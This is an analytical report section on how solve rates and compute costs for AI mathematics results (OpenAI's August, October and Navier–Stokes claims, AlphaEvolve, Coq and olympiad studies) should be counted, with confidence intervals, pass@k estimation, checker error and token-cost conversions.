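
The 45% may also include results that OpenAI later considered too minor to publish, or the model may have had more computation for each problem. To compare the figures, a reader would need the earlier list or a good description of it, the date it was finalized, and the rule for counting partial results. Without these, the 45% is best left out of any account of the model's reliability.

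### Announcements without a denominator

For its ten August results, OpenAI chose problems that had been open for at least a decade without progress on the main result. It did not say how many problems it tried, or whether it applied this criterion before or after running the model. If it applied the criterion before, the ten may be all the model's successes on a list of such problems. If it applied the criterion after, the model may also have solved problems that did not qualify.

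The only figure for how many problems OpenAI tried is hearsay. On 2 September theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on the mathematicians' social network Mathstodon, quoted "word on the math streets of SF" that OpenAI had tried "something like 500 problems to get their 10 solutions". The account attributed this to "inside sources" (its quotation marks) and calculated a success rate of about 2%. No named source has confirmed the 500. Even if it is accurate, the success rate could be higher, because OpenAI called the ten solutions "a selection" and the model may have solved more. With 30 solutions among 500 problems, for example, the rate would be 6%.

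The most accurate way to report the August figure is to say that ten problems were solved and the number tried is unpublished. The rumor, if it appears at all, belongs in a separate sentence.

In late May OpenAI announced that its model had disproved the unit-distance conjecture. In early June Ursula Martin, a mathematician and computer scientist at Oxford who helped write the Leiden Declaration, told The New York Times that OpenAI had put a great deal of resources into Erdős problems and "got lucky with this one", and complained that "We are not told about the model's failures." Rodrigo Ochigame, a historian and anthropologist at Leiden University who also helped write the declaration, said that OpenAI had not disclosed anything about its methods, prompts, training data or use of computation either.

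Neither objection concerns the proof. Martin called the result remarkable, and New Savanna also quotes the number theorist Jacob Tsimerman as saying that any journal should accept the paper. The unreported failures matter because OpenAI drew a more general conclusion. According to Shein, the company said better mathematical reasoning could make AI "a stronger research partner" and help researchers with problems that would otherwise take too long. Mathematicians deciding whether to rely on AI for this need to know how often it fails.

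OpenAI's October disclosure gave the kind of count Martin wanted, but for a different set of problems. The company has said that the unit-distance disproof came from an evaluation of an unreleased model, which presumably included other problems. Bloom's site listed roughly 700 open Erdős problems in early 2026. If the model solved only this one, its solve rate was 0.14% if it tried all of them, or 5% if it tried 20.

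A short calculation makes Martin's word "lucky" more precise. Suppose a system has a 0.5% chance of solving each of 200 famous problems, and that its successes are independent. The chance that it fails on all 200 is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%, so it has a 63% chance of solving at least one. A success somewhere on the list would therefore not be unusual, though which problem the system solved would be a matter of luck. An observer who saw only the announcement might assume a success rate far higher than 0.5%.

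Because the AlphaEvolve study reports all 67 outcomes, readers can choose between a 34% rate that counts only improvements and an 88% rate that also counts matches. If the team had published only the 23 improvements, as many laboratories publish only their successes, nobody outside the team could have calculated either rate.

The 34% covers only problems that the four mathematicians chose, and each problem had a best known result that AlphaEvolve could try to beat. Many questions in mathematics have no such result, and the study gives little indication of how AlphaEvolve would do on them, so the figure isn't a general measure of its ability.

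### What a confidence interval covers

Even with a full count and a well-chosen list, a solve rate has random error. A system that solved 12 of 100 problems might have solved 8 or 16 of another 100 of the same kind. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the solve rate on the whole pool the problems came from. If someone drew many random sets of problems from that pool and calculated an interval for each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the pool's true rate.

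For a large set, the usual formula is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the observed solve rate and n is the number of problems tried. For the October results, p is 0.093 and n is 4,000. Multiplying 0.093 by 0.907 and dividing by 4,000 gives 0.0000211, whose square root is 0.0046. Multiplying this by 1.96 gives 0.009, or 0.9 percentage points. The interval therefore runs from 8.4% to 10.2%.

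The formula breaks down when a system solves nothing. With p equal to zero, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as if a hundred failures proved that the system could never succeed. The Wilson interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, avoids this. It includes every possible true rate for which the observed result would fall within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from that possible true rate instead of the observed one. Writing z for 1.96, its two ends are

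(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

When p is zero, the lower end is zero and the upper end simplifies to z² ÷ (n + z²). For 0 of 100, that is 3.84 ÷ 103.84, or 3.7%.

Three language models scored zero in a small study of Coq, a proof assistant that, like Lean, checks each step of a formal proof. In *Can Open-Weight LLMs Produce Kernel-Verified Coq Proofs?*, Ryan, Erfan and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same 100 theorems from real software projects, with one attempt at each. Gemma 4 proved 12, Llama 3.3 proved 8 and DeepSeek Coder V2 Lite proved 1. Qwen 3.5, Mistral Small 3.1 and GPT-OSS proved none. These are small models that anyone can download, and they had no tools or chance to correct their mistakes, so the scores don't show what the best systems can do in Coq.

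The Wilson intervals for these and some of the earlier figures are as follows:

| Result | Solved and tried | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October, all results | 372 of about 4,000 | 9.3% | 8.4% to 10.2% |
| OpenAI, October, full solutions | 234 of about 4,000 | 5.9% | 5.2% to 6.6% |
| OpenAI, August, rumored count | 10 of about 500 | 2.0% | 1.1% to 3.6% |
| AlphaEvolve, improvements only | 23 of 67 | 34% | 24% to 46% |
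| Gemma 4 in Coq | 12 of 100 | 12% | 7.0% to 19.8% |
| DeepSeek Coder V2 Lite in Coq | 1 of 100 | 1% | 0.2% to 5.4% |
| Qwen 3.5, Mistral Small 3.1 and GPT-OSS in Coq, each | 0 of 100 | 0% | 0% to 3.7% |

A model that can prove 3% of such theorems still has a 4.8% chance of failing on all 100 (0.97¹⁰⁰). So the three zeros do not show that those models cannot write a Coq proof, or even that they are worse than DeepSeek's model, which proved one theorem. Ryan and colleagues did not test whether any two models differed by more than chance, so they make no claim about such differences.

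The intervals mean more for the Coq study than for most announcements because of how the researchers chose the theorems. They fixed the rules before generating any of the study's proofs and ordered the candidates using only each theorem's set, its identifier and a fixed date. They then went down the list, taking no more than ten theorems from any project, until they had 100, and recorded the reason for every exclusion. If the rules had produced too few theorems, they would have stopped the experiment rather than change the rules.

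The researchers left out theorems whose prompts would have exceeded 24,000 tokens and those whose original human proofs would not run in the test environment, so the intervals apply only to theorems that pass both checks. The scores also depend on the mix of difficulty. Every theorem the models proved had a short or medium-length human proof, so a set with more long proofs would probably have given lower scores, possibly below the intervals in the table.

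The October interval is less well justified, because OpenAI has not described the 4,000 problems as a random sample from any pool. Many of the results also depend on one another, so the model's successes and failures probably came in clusters. If the 4,000 problems contained only as much information as 1,000 independent ones, the margin would double to 1.8 points. The count is also only "about" 4,000, and the rate would be 9.9% with 3,750 problems or 8.8% with 4,250.

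Selection can easily cause larger errors than any of these. If OpenAI withheld 100 correct but minor solutions, the model's rate of correct answers was 11.8%, outside the interval of 8.4% to 10.2%. Trying more problems would not reduce this error if OpenAI withheld the same share of results. With 40,000 problems and the same solve rate, the margin would shrink to 0.3 points, but the error from selection would stay the same size.

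The August and October rates raise the same issue. If the rumored 500 is right and the ten results were all the model's successes, the two confidence intervals do not overlap, and chance alone is a poor explanation for the rise from 2% to 9.3%. The newer model may well be better, but OpenAI could also have produced much of the rise by adding easier problems to the list, and confidence intervals cannot distinguish between these explanations.

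## Counting the attempts made on each problem

An attempt here means one run of the system on one problem from a fresh start. The number of attempts can change a solve rate as much as the choice of problems can. If OpenAI's model tried each of the 4,000 October problems once, its average chance of solving a problem in a single attempt was 9.3%. If it tried each problem five times and OpenAI kept any solution it found, that average could have been as low as 1.9%. OpenAI would have released the same 372 results in both cases.

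### Ways to score repeated attempts

Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving a certain problem each time it tries, and it makes five attempts. Its score ranges from 33% to 99.97%, depending on what counts as success:

| Measure | What counts as success | Question it answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | A single attempt is right | What should someone expect who asks once? | 80% |
| pass@k | At least one of k attempts is right | Can the system find a solution within k attempts? | 99.97% |
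| Best-of-n | The attempt that a person or program picks out of n is right | How well does the system do together with whoever picks? | 80% if the pick is random, 99.97% if it is perfect |
| Majority voting | The most common answer is right | Does the model give the right answer more often than any other? | 94% if only two answers are possible |
| Success on all k | Every attempt is right | Can someone rely on the system every time? | 33% |

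A laboratory that tries open problems repeatedly and publishes whatever worked reports something close to pass@k. A mathematician who plans to ask once and use the answer needs pass@1. Someone building the model into software that runs unattended may care most about success on all k attempts.

Majority voting requires answers that a program can compare, such as numbers. It is of little use for proofs, because two correct proofs of the same theorem rarely look alike. It can also lower the solve rate. If a model gives the right answer to a problem 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, additional attempts make the wrong answer more likely to win the vote.

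### Calculating and estimating pass@k

Let p be the chance that one attempt at a given problem succeeds. The attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 5%, the chance that twenty attempts all fail is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so pass@20 is 64%.

It is reasonable to assume that attempts are independent when each starts fresh from the same prompt, but not when later attempts build on earlier ones. During the Navier–Stokes work, for example, OpenAI's staff added the new result on the Euler equations to the agents' prompts, which presumably gave later agents a better chance than earlier ones.

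Nobody knows p in advance, so testers make n attempts and count the number c that are right. They could then put c/n into the formula as an estimate of p, but the result is too low on average, because an underestimate of p lowers the answer more than an equal overestimate raises it. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used an estimator without this bias:

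1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is therefore the share of possible sets of k attempts that contain no correct attempt.

Suppose a model makes 20 attempts and one is right. To estimate pass@10, a tester calculates C(19, 10) = 92,378 and C(20, 10) = 184,756. The ratio is one half, so the estimate is 50%. This is because ten attempts picked at random from the twenty are as likely to include the right one as to leave it out. Putting 1/20 into the first formula would have given 40%.

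"Unbiased" means that the estimates would average out to the true pass@k if the tester repeated the whole experiment many times, but a single estimate can still be far off. The estimator is also crude when k is close to n. At k = n, it gives each problem 100% if any attempt was right and 0% otherwise, so careful testers make many more attempts than the k they want to report.

### Why pass@1 does not determine pass@k

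The formula applies to one problem, but a solve rate covers a whole set, and p differs from problem to problem. Here are three sets on which a model has the same average pass@1:

| Set of problems | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every problem has p = 5% | 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| A tenth have p = 50%, the rest 0 | 5% | 9.7% | 10% | 10% |
| A twentieth have p = 100%, the rest 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

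On the first set, it is worth continuing to try. On the second, nearly all the benefit comes from the first five attempts, and on the third, retrying wastes money. A reader who knows only that pass@1 is 5% can't tell which case applies.

The same problem arises in working back from five attempts to one. Suppose a system solves 9.3% of a set with five attempts at each problem. If every problem had the same p, then 1 − (1 − p)⁵ = 0.093, which gives p = 1.9%, the figure at the start of this section. If the system always solved 9.3% of the problems and never solved the others, its average pass@1 would be 9.3%. Any other mix gives an average between these two.

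Real sets of problems look more like a mixture of the table's rows than like any single row. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem and measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solved. Coverage is the average pass@k for the set. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt at each and 56% with 250.

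If the model had had a 15.9% chance of solving each issue per attempt, 250 attempts would have solved practically all of them. Even with a 1% chance per attempt, it would solve an issue 92% of the time. So its chance per attempt must have been below 1%, and possibly zero, for most of the 44% that remained unsolved. Brown and colleagues found that coverage often grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of attempts, so going from 10 attempts to 100 added about as many percentage points as going from 100 to 1,000.

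These models are now old, and fixing software differs from proving theorems. There is much less data for research mathematics. Naskręcki's *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem* examines eleven independent attempts by a language model, under identical conditions, at one problem in arithmetic algebraic geometry. The answer is an exact large integer, and reaching it takes a chain of seven steps, each requiring a different mathematical insight. One of the eleven attempts was correct.

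An announcement based on these attempts could truthfully say that the model had solved the problem. The estimated pass@1 is 1 in 11, or 9%, and the estimated pass@5 is 45%, but both figures are very uncertain. The 95% Wilson interval for pass@1 runs from 1.6% to 38%, so the chance of at least one success in twenty attempts could be anywhere from 28% to nearly 100%. Majority voting would not have helped, since only one attempt produced the right integer.

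Naskręcki found that the eleven attempts, ten of which failed, together covered most of what a solution needs, and calls this a "last-mile problem". This could happen if, for example, a solution had seven steps and the model had an independent 71% chance of getting each one right. It would then get all seven right in only 9% of attempts (0.71⁷), but each step would almost certainly be right in at least one of eleven attempts. A mathematician who could recognize and combine the correct steps might therefore get much more out of the model than its pass@1 suggests.

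### Picking one answer out of many

A correct answer among many attempts is useful only if someone can identify it. Brown and colleagues also tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, on competition mathematics problems. As attempts per problem increased from 100 to 10,000, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, rose from 83% to 98%. But when they selected one answer per problem, using majority voting or a model trained to score answers, the share answered correctly rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. With 10,000 attempts, the selected answer was wrong on more than half the problems, even though the model had produced a correct answer to almost all of them.

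MathArena, a project at ETH Zurich that tests models on new competition problems, got better results from selection. For *Not Even Bronze* (2025), it ran several publicly available models on the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Each model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, then compared them two at a time in a knockout tournament of 31 comparisons. Human graders marked only the winning solution.

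The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 13 of 42 points (31%), below the 19 required for a bronze medal. One of MathArena's human judges read some of the solutions from before the tournament. Many were poor, and the judge estimated that the models would have scored below 10% without the tournament's selection. If that is right, Gemini's score was more than three times what a typical single attempt would have earned.

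The judge also noticed that some rejected solutions read more smoothly than the winners but contained more mistakes, which suggests that the models were judging more than style. Still, the 31% is a best-of-32 score, so it isn't comparable to another model's pass@1, and it doesn't mean that Gemini 2.5 Pro would earn about 31% of the points if asked once.

Terence Tao made a similar point about the olympiad that summer. If a team leader could collect solutions from all six students and submit only the best one for each question, a team that would normally struggle to win bronze might reliably reach gold. The laboratories' medal claims that year also raised the question of how many attempts lay behind each submitted solution.

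### Retries with an unreliable checker

An open problem has no answer key, so somebody or something must decide which attempts succeeded. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem in each attempt, and a checker passes every right proof and 2% of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts:

- Right proofs: 100, of which 100 pass
- Wrong proofs: 9,900, of which 198 pass
- Share of accepted proofs that are right: 100 ÷ 298 = 34%

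The checker rejects 98% of wrong proofs, but wrong proofs are 99 times as common as right ones, so about two thirds of the proofs it accepts are wrong.

Now suppose the system keeps trying until the checker accepts a proof, up to a limit of 100 attempts. It gets an accepted proof 95% of the time, but only a third of accepted proofs are correct, so its true solve rate is 32%. With a perfect checker, it would be 63%. The checker's errors reduce the solve rate by nearly half because the system stops at the first proof accepted, even if that proof is wrong.

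The damage is worse when the set includes problems the model can't solve. Suppose that in a set of 1,000 problems, the model has a 50% chance per attempt of solving each of 100 problems and no chance of solving the other 900. The checker is the same as before, and the system again stops at the first accepted proof.

| | One attempt per problem | Up to 20 attempts per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Right proofs accepted | 50 | 98 |
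| Wrong proofs accepted | 19 | 301 |
| Precision | 72% | 25% |

Retrying nearly doubled the number of correct proofs but produced about sixteen times as many wrong ones. Most of the solvable problems are solved within a few attempts, so further attempts mainly give the checker more chances to accept a wrong proof for the others. A laboratory that reported "399 candidate solutions" would be reporting mostly errors, and one that measured its precision with single attempts would greatly overestimate its precision with twenty.

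This calculation assumes that the checker's mistakes are independent. If the checker always misses the same kind of gap, some wrong proofs will pass every time and others never will, so running it several times on each proof helps less than the arithmetic suggests. If five independent checks each passed 2% of wrong proofs, about three in a billion would pass all five, but five runs of one model on the same proof are unlikely to do that well.

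In the Aletheia study, an AI verifier passed 137 fundamentally flawed answers and passed no answer for another 488 problems. If all 488 had ended in wrong answers, the verifier would have passed 137 of 625 wrong answers, or 22%. The share was higher if some of the 488 were right or had no answer. The rate may be this high partly because Aletheia revises an answer after its verifier finds fault with it, so a wrong proof can get several chances to pass within one run.

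People make mistakes in checking too. When OpenAI submitted proofs for the ten First Proof questions in February 2026, it initially believed its answer to problem 2 was likely correct. It concluded that the proof was wrong after reading the official commentary and analysis by other mathematicians. A team checking thousands of attempts by hand, rather than ten, would have to expect more such mistakes, especially from tired readers looking for the rare success.

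### What a Lean check changes

Lean's kernel reduces the checker's error rate on the logic of a proof to practically zero. In the example with 1,000 problems, the right-hand column would then contain about 100 accepted proofs, all of them right. The only downside of retries would be the extra computation.

The more attempts a model makes, the more important it is that the formal statement matches the original problem. Suppose someone translates a problem into Lean and accidentally leaves out a condition, which allows an easy proof that doesn't address the original question. If the model has a 1% chance of finding that proof in each attempt, it has a 63% chance of finding it in 100 attempts, and Lean's kernel would accept it.

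Letting the model write a new formal statement on every attempt is riskier still. Suppose it proves the real theorem in 1% of attempts, and in another 2% it mistakenly writes an easier statement and proves that. Then only a third of the proofs that pass Lean would answer the original question, which is about as bad as the unreliable checker above. Fixing the statement before anyone starts, as Lean Eval does, removes this source of error. A person then needs to check only one statement per problem, however many attempts follow.

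By 10 October, 42% of the October results had a complete Lean proof, so the number of attempts does not affect whether those formal theorems are true. To estimate the chance of an error in the other 58%, a reader would need to know how many candidate proofs the model wrote and how OpenAI chose among them.

### Attempts inside a single run

Even when a laboratory reports its number of attempts, the count may leave out most of them, because a single reported run can contain parallel samples, subagents and repeated revisions.

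Parallel samples are the hardest to see because a model product can generate them internally. Gemini Deep Think, the model in Aletheia, explores several possible solutions at once and can combine them before it answers. A user who sends one prompt and gets one reply sees a single attempt, though the system may have tried and dropped a dozen approaches.

Subagents are additional copies of a model that work on parts of a problem or on rival approaches. The Navier–Stokes effort, with about 10,000 agents in the successful group alone, was one run of a very large system. That description is more accurate than "one successful attempt" or "one success among more than 10,000." The agents exchanged messages, so they were not making independent attempts, and the pass@k formula does not apply to them.

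Revision means the system reviews its own draft and tries again. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025*, built a harness for this using the same model that had scored 31% in MathArena's evaluation. The model wrote a solution, improved it, and checked it for errors, then corrected any it found and checked again. The harness accepted a solution only after it passed the check repeatedly. With this procedure and a short hint on two of the problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved five of the six olympiad problems.

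The contrast with MathArena's score shows how much depends on the harness, though the difference can't be attributed entirely to revision, given the hints and the different graders. "One attempt" also needs a definition, because Huang and Yang's harness might call the model dozens of times before it returns an answer, while an attempt in the study of Coq proofs by Ryan and colleagues was a single reply.

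If a model has a 5% chance of proving a certain theorem on each try, a harness that lets it try up to 20 times and returns the first proof Lean accepts will produce a proof in 64% of runs. One laboratory could therefore accurately report a pass@1 of 64% by counting each run of the harness as one attempt, while another could accurately report 5% for the same model and theorem by counting each try.

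A solve rate measures the model and harness together, so the most useful convention is to count one run of both, from a fresh start until the system stops, as one attempt. A report should account for what happens during the run in its description of the harness and in the amount of computation used. Under this convention, 64% is a correct pass@1 for the harness in the example, but it should not be attributed to the model alone.

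### One prompt and one agent in the October release

Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), quoting Scientific American, reports OpenAI's claim that a single agent produced almost all of the 372 results from a single prompt. Dent reports the claim as "most results". The difference matters a little because "most" could mean 200 results, while "almost all" suggests at least 350.

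The 372 results took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro each on average, or about 1,116 hours in total. If one agent working for an hour uses about as much compute as an hour of Pro, 10,000 agents would use about nine times that total in an hour. So no result included in the average can have come from a group of agents as large as the one that solved Navier–Stokes, as Leech and colleagues also conclude.

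Smaller groups of agents are harder to rule out. Ten agents working for three hours each would use 30 hours, and at most 37 results, or 10% of the release, could have taken that long without exceeding the total. The claim that most results came from a single agent therefore fits the average well, but readers have to trust the company that "almost all" did.

The amount of text ChatGPT Pro generates in an hour is also unclear. Leech and colleagues guess that three hours correspond to between 1 million and 20 million tokens. The low figure is about 93 tokens per second, a plausible speed for a model writing a single text. The high figure is about 1,850 tokens per second, which would require some 20 texts written in parallel at that speed. A "single agent" could therefore mean one text or about twenty written at once, and the estimate is too rough to favor either.

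More importantly, the statement doesn't include the number of attempts. If someone sends the same prompt to five new agents, or a thousand, and keeps the one proof that works, it is still true that a single agent produced that proof from a single prompt. OpenAI published figures for the number of problems tried, but its announcement doesn't include the number of attempts at each.

If every problem got the same number of attempts, the 9.3% solve rate would be consistent with these values for the model's average pass@1:

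| Attempts per problem | Lowest possible pass@1 | Highest possible pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| 2 | 4.8% | 9.3% |
| 5 | 1.9% | 9.3% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.3% |

The average of three hours could cover only the successful attempt or all the attempts at a problem that the model eventually solved. If the model made five attempts at a typical solved problem, that problem took about 15 hours of computation under the first reading and three hours, or about 36 minutes per attempt, under the second. The price of solving another problem would differ by a factor of five.

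OpenAI may also have given some problems more attempts than others. This could help explain why the model apparently did better on the 500 most important problems, solving at least 18% of those it tried, than on the rest, where it solved at most 8.1%. Suppose it tried each important problem ten times and each of the others once. Its chance of solving an important problem on a single attempt could then have been as low as 2%, about a quarter of its chance on the others. One would expect a lower chance on the important problems if they are harder. To test this explanation, an outsider would need the number of attempts at each of the 4,000 problems, including those the model never solved.

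## Putting the compute spent on each problem on one scale

One attempt at a problem can use thousands of times as much computation as another, so the number of attempts is a poor measure of effort. OpenAI has described the effort behind its results in different units: hours of ChatGPT Pro for the October average, dollars for the August results, agents and hours for the work on the Euler equations, and agents, hours and output tokens for the Navier–Stokes solution. A reader has to convert these figures to the same unit before comparing them.

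### Converting between tokens, hours and dollars

Output tokens are the tokens a model writes, including its working. They are the most convenient common unit of compute, because a given model does a broadly similar amount of computation for each one. They are less reliable for comparing models, because a larger model does more computation per token.

Readers can convert a token count to dollars by multiplying it by a public price, such as the $50 per million output tokens that Willison used for GPT-6 Astra.

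An agent-hour is one agent running for one hour. Converting agent-hours to tokens requires knowing how fast the agent writes. At 50 tokens per second, an agent writes 180,000 tokens in an hour, which would cost $9 at Astra's price. An agent that spent half its time waiting for code to finish would write half as many.

The hour of ChatGPT Pro is the hardest unit to convert. Leech and colleagues roughly estimate that three hours use 1 million to 20 million tokens, a twentyfold range. Subscribers pay a flat monthly fee, so there is no official hourly price. OpenAI also used the unit to describe a different, unreleased model, so its figure depends on how the company converted that model's computation into Pro hours.

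| Unit | Output tokens | Price at $50 per million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 agent-hour at 50 tokens per second | 180,000 | $9 |
| 1 hour of ChatGPT Pro, low estimate | 330,000 | $17 |
| 1 hour of ChatGPT Pro, high estimate | 6.7 million | $333 |

An hour of Pro could therefore represent about two agent-hours or nearly forty.

### What the units leave out

A count of output tokens omits everything the model reads. This matters most for agents, because the harness usually feeds the model's earlier work back to it at each step. For example, an agent that writes 10,000 tokens at each of 50 steps produces 500,000 output tokens. If it rereads all its earlier output at each step, it also takes in 10,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 49) = 12.25 million input tokens, about 25 times as many.

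Companies charge less for input than for output, and often much less for text the model has recently processed. At $50 per million tokens, the output in this example costs $25. The input would add $61 at $5 per million, or $6 at 50 cents per million. A price based only on output would therefore be less than a third of the full cost at the higher input rate and about four-fifths at the lower one. The limit of a million tokens per problem in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* avoids this error by counting both input and output.

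List prices also differ from what the computation costs the company, which may sell at a profit or a loss. In August OpenAI was offering 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its best ChatGPT models. A proof would cost those users nothing, though it would take just as much computation. An unreleased model has no list price, so anyone pricing its work has to use another model's price.

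None of these units includes training. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, argued that the price of the August results should include some of the cost of developing Astra. A funder deciding whether to build such a system needs to count that cost, but a mathematician who wants to know the cost of trying one more problem can ignore it, because the company has already paid it. Training and running costs were hard to separate during the Navier–Stokes work, because OpenAI was still training the model and switched the agents to a newer version partway through.

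Compute figures also leave out people's time. For its First Proof submissions in February, OpenAI had people choose the best of a few attempts on some problems, and it sometimes asked the model to expand or clarify a proof after experts commented on it. In First Proof's second round, at least one AI system answered six or seven of the ten problems essentially correctly. But Scientific American reported that the systems also produced "copious amounts of garbage" and that people had to make "heroic interventions" to find the good answers.

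This labor can cost more than the tokens. If a specialist charges $100 an hour and takes ten hours to check a proof, each check costs $1,000. At a precision of 20%, that comes to $5,000 for each correct proof, while three hours of Pro would cost $50 to $1,000 at Astra's price. A Lean proof removes most of the checking cost, but someone still has to check the formal statement.

### October's three hours, with the failures added

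With failures included, the cost per solved problem is the average cost per attempted problem divided by the solve rate.

OpenAI's average of three Pro hours for October covers the 372 results but not the other 3,600 or so problems the model tried. If the failures also took three hours each, the total would be 4,000 × 3 = 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours per result. At Astra's price, each result would cost between $540 and $10,800.

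The assumption that failures cost the same is a guess, and it has a large effect on the answer:

| Average time on each failure | Total time | Time per result (372) | Time per full solution (234) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4,744 hours | 13 hours | 20 hours |
| 3 hours | 12,000 hours | 32 hours | 51 hours |
| 10 hours | 37,396 hours | 101 hours | 160 hours |

Failures could well use more compute than successes, because a system can stop when it finds a proof but may otherwise continue until it reaches its limit. The last row would apply if the limit was ten hours and every failure used all of it. Failures could also use less compute than successes, if the model often stopped early for lack of progress.

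Besides the theorem about the zeros of the zeta function, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* names another result from outside the standard procedure, a proof of the Hodge conjecture for a special class of geometric objects called CM abelian varieties. The article gives the three hours as the average for the standard procedure, so the figure may leave out both results.

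A single exception that used far more compute than the other results could raise the overall average a great deal. If one result took 10,000 hours and the other 371 took three hours each, the mean for all 372 would be 30 hours. If each failure also took three hours and was included in the total, the exception would raise the average per result from 32 hours to 59. The exception matters for estimating the compute used for the whole release, but a mathematician planning to use the standard procedure could reasonably ignore it.

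OpenAI's "average" of three hours may also be a median. Multiplying it by 372 would then not give the total time spent on the results, because a few long runs could have used most of that time.

### August's $2,000

OpenAI put the cost of the August results at roughly $2,000. On the day of the announcement, Willison took this to mean less than $2,000 for each result, while thezvi took it as the total for all ten. OpenAI's wording supports the second reading, because it gives the $2,000 as the cost of the "total number of tokens needed to find solutions to these problems". The average is therefore about $200 per result.

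The $200 covers only the search for a solution. It excludes preparing the manuscripts, which people did afterwards with the model's help, and the Lean proofs, which the model wrote. OpenAI also calculated the figure at Sol's price, although an internal version of Astra did the work. If Sol cost half as much per token as Astra, the same tokens would cost $4,000 at Astra's price, or $400 per result.

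The phrase "needed to find solutions" also suggests that the figure leaves out the problems that the model failed to solve. There were some. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said that the company had tried other major problems without success, though it "didn't spend a lot on each problem". Brown did not give a number. If each failure cost as much as the average success, the cost per result would depend on the number of problems tried as follows:

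| Problems tried | Total at $200 each | Cost per result | Cost per result on Willison's reading ($2,000 each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $2,000 | $200 | $2,000 |
| 50 | $10,000 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| 100 | $20,000 | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| 500 | $100,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 |

Misreading the announcement changes the cost by a factor of ten, but not knowing how many problems OpenAI tried could change it by a factor of fifty. The last row uses the unconfirmed rumor that theHigherGeometer passed on. A total of $100,000 would be plausible for a laboratory. According to Willison, Anthropic had spent that much on tokens a few days earlier searching for weaknesses in cryptography.

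These figures do not show whether solutions became cheaper between August and October. Counting only successes, each result cost $200 in August and between $50 and $1,000 in October. Including failures, each cost between $200 and $10,000 in August, if the rumored 500 is an upper limit, and between $540 and $10,800 in October. These last two ranges overlap almost completely, and the figures use different prices, Sol's for August and Astra's for October.

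### The Navier–Stokes run

OpenAI reported about 130 billion output tokens for Navier–Stokes, which would cost $6.5 million at Astra's price. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that company executives told reporters solving the problem had cost "millions of dollars". The two figures agree, but the executives may also have multiplied the token count by a price, so their statement is weak evidence of what the computation cost OpenAI. The model OpenAI used was also significantly more capable than Astra and may have cost more per token to run.

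The number of agents gives a rough check on the token count. If 10,000 agents had run for all 88 hours, or 880,000 agent-hours, each would have written about 41 tokens per second. The large group probably ran for less time, because OpenAI's staff moved agents to Navier–Stokes only after seeing the Euler solution, which took about 50 hours. If the Euler work began at the start of the 88 hours and the group reached full size right after the solution, the group ran for 38 hours, or 380,000 agent-hours, and each agent wrote about 95 tokens per second. Both speeds are plausible for a model writing a single text, so the reported token count is consistent with the reported number of agents. Other groups working on the same problem produced some of the tokens, which would lower both speeds.

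OpenAI gave no token count for the Euler result, but we can estimate one from the same speeds. Nearly 100 agents working for 50 hours is about 5,000 agent-hours. That would be 0.7 to 1.7 billion tokens, or $37,000 to $86,000, which is around 1% of the Navier–Stokes figure.

All these efforts can now go on one scale:

| Effort | Output tokens | Price at $50 per million |
|---|---|---|
| One FrontierMath problem, at most | 1 million, including input | $50 |
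| October, average result | 1 to 20 million | $50 to $1,000 |
| October, per result with failures at equal cost | 11 to 215 million | $540 to $10,800 |
| Euler equations | 0.7 to 1.7 billion | $37,000 to $86,000 |
| Navier–Stokes | 130 billion | $6.5 million |
| All problems in the September effort | 300 billion | $15 million |

The Navier–Stokes solution took 130 billion output tokens, between 6,500 and 130,000 times as many as the average October result. It probably also took more than the entire October evaluation. If failed attempts used as many tokens as successful ones, the 4,000 October problems took between 4 and 80 billion tokens in total, and Navier–Stokes took between 1.6 and 32 times as many. At October's rate of tokens per result, 130 billion tokens would have produced roughly 600 to 12,000 more results, if OpenAI could have found enough suitable problems. A tally of solved problems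 would therefore make Navier–Stokes look like a terrible use of money, which is a weakness of such tallies, since few of those results would have mattered as much.

The other 170 billion tokens, 57% of the total, went to problems other than Navier–Stokes. The cost of solving a Millennium Prize Problem in September should include them, which brings it to $15 million. If the Euler result counts as a second success, the cost is $7.5 million per success. Some of the 170 billion tokens also contributed to the Navier–Stokes proof through the Euler solution, so the $6.5 million is closer to the cost of the last stage than to the cost of the whole proof.

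The $15 million figure is incomplete because OpenAI counted only output tokens. The Navier–Stokes agents sent 2.7 million messages. If an average message was 1,000 tokens long and ten agents read it, reading the messages alone would have taken 27 billion input tokens. GPT-6 Astra also spent another 17 hours writing and checking the Lean proof, and OpenAI did not say whether its token count includes that work.

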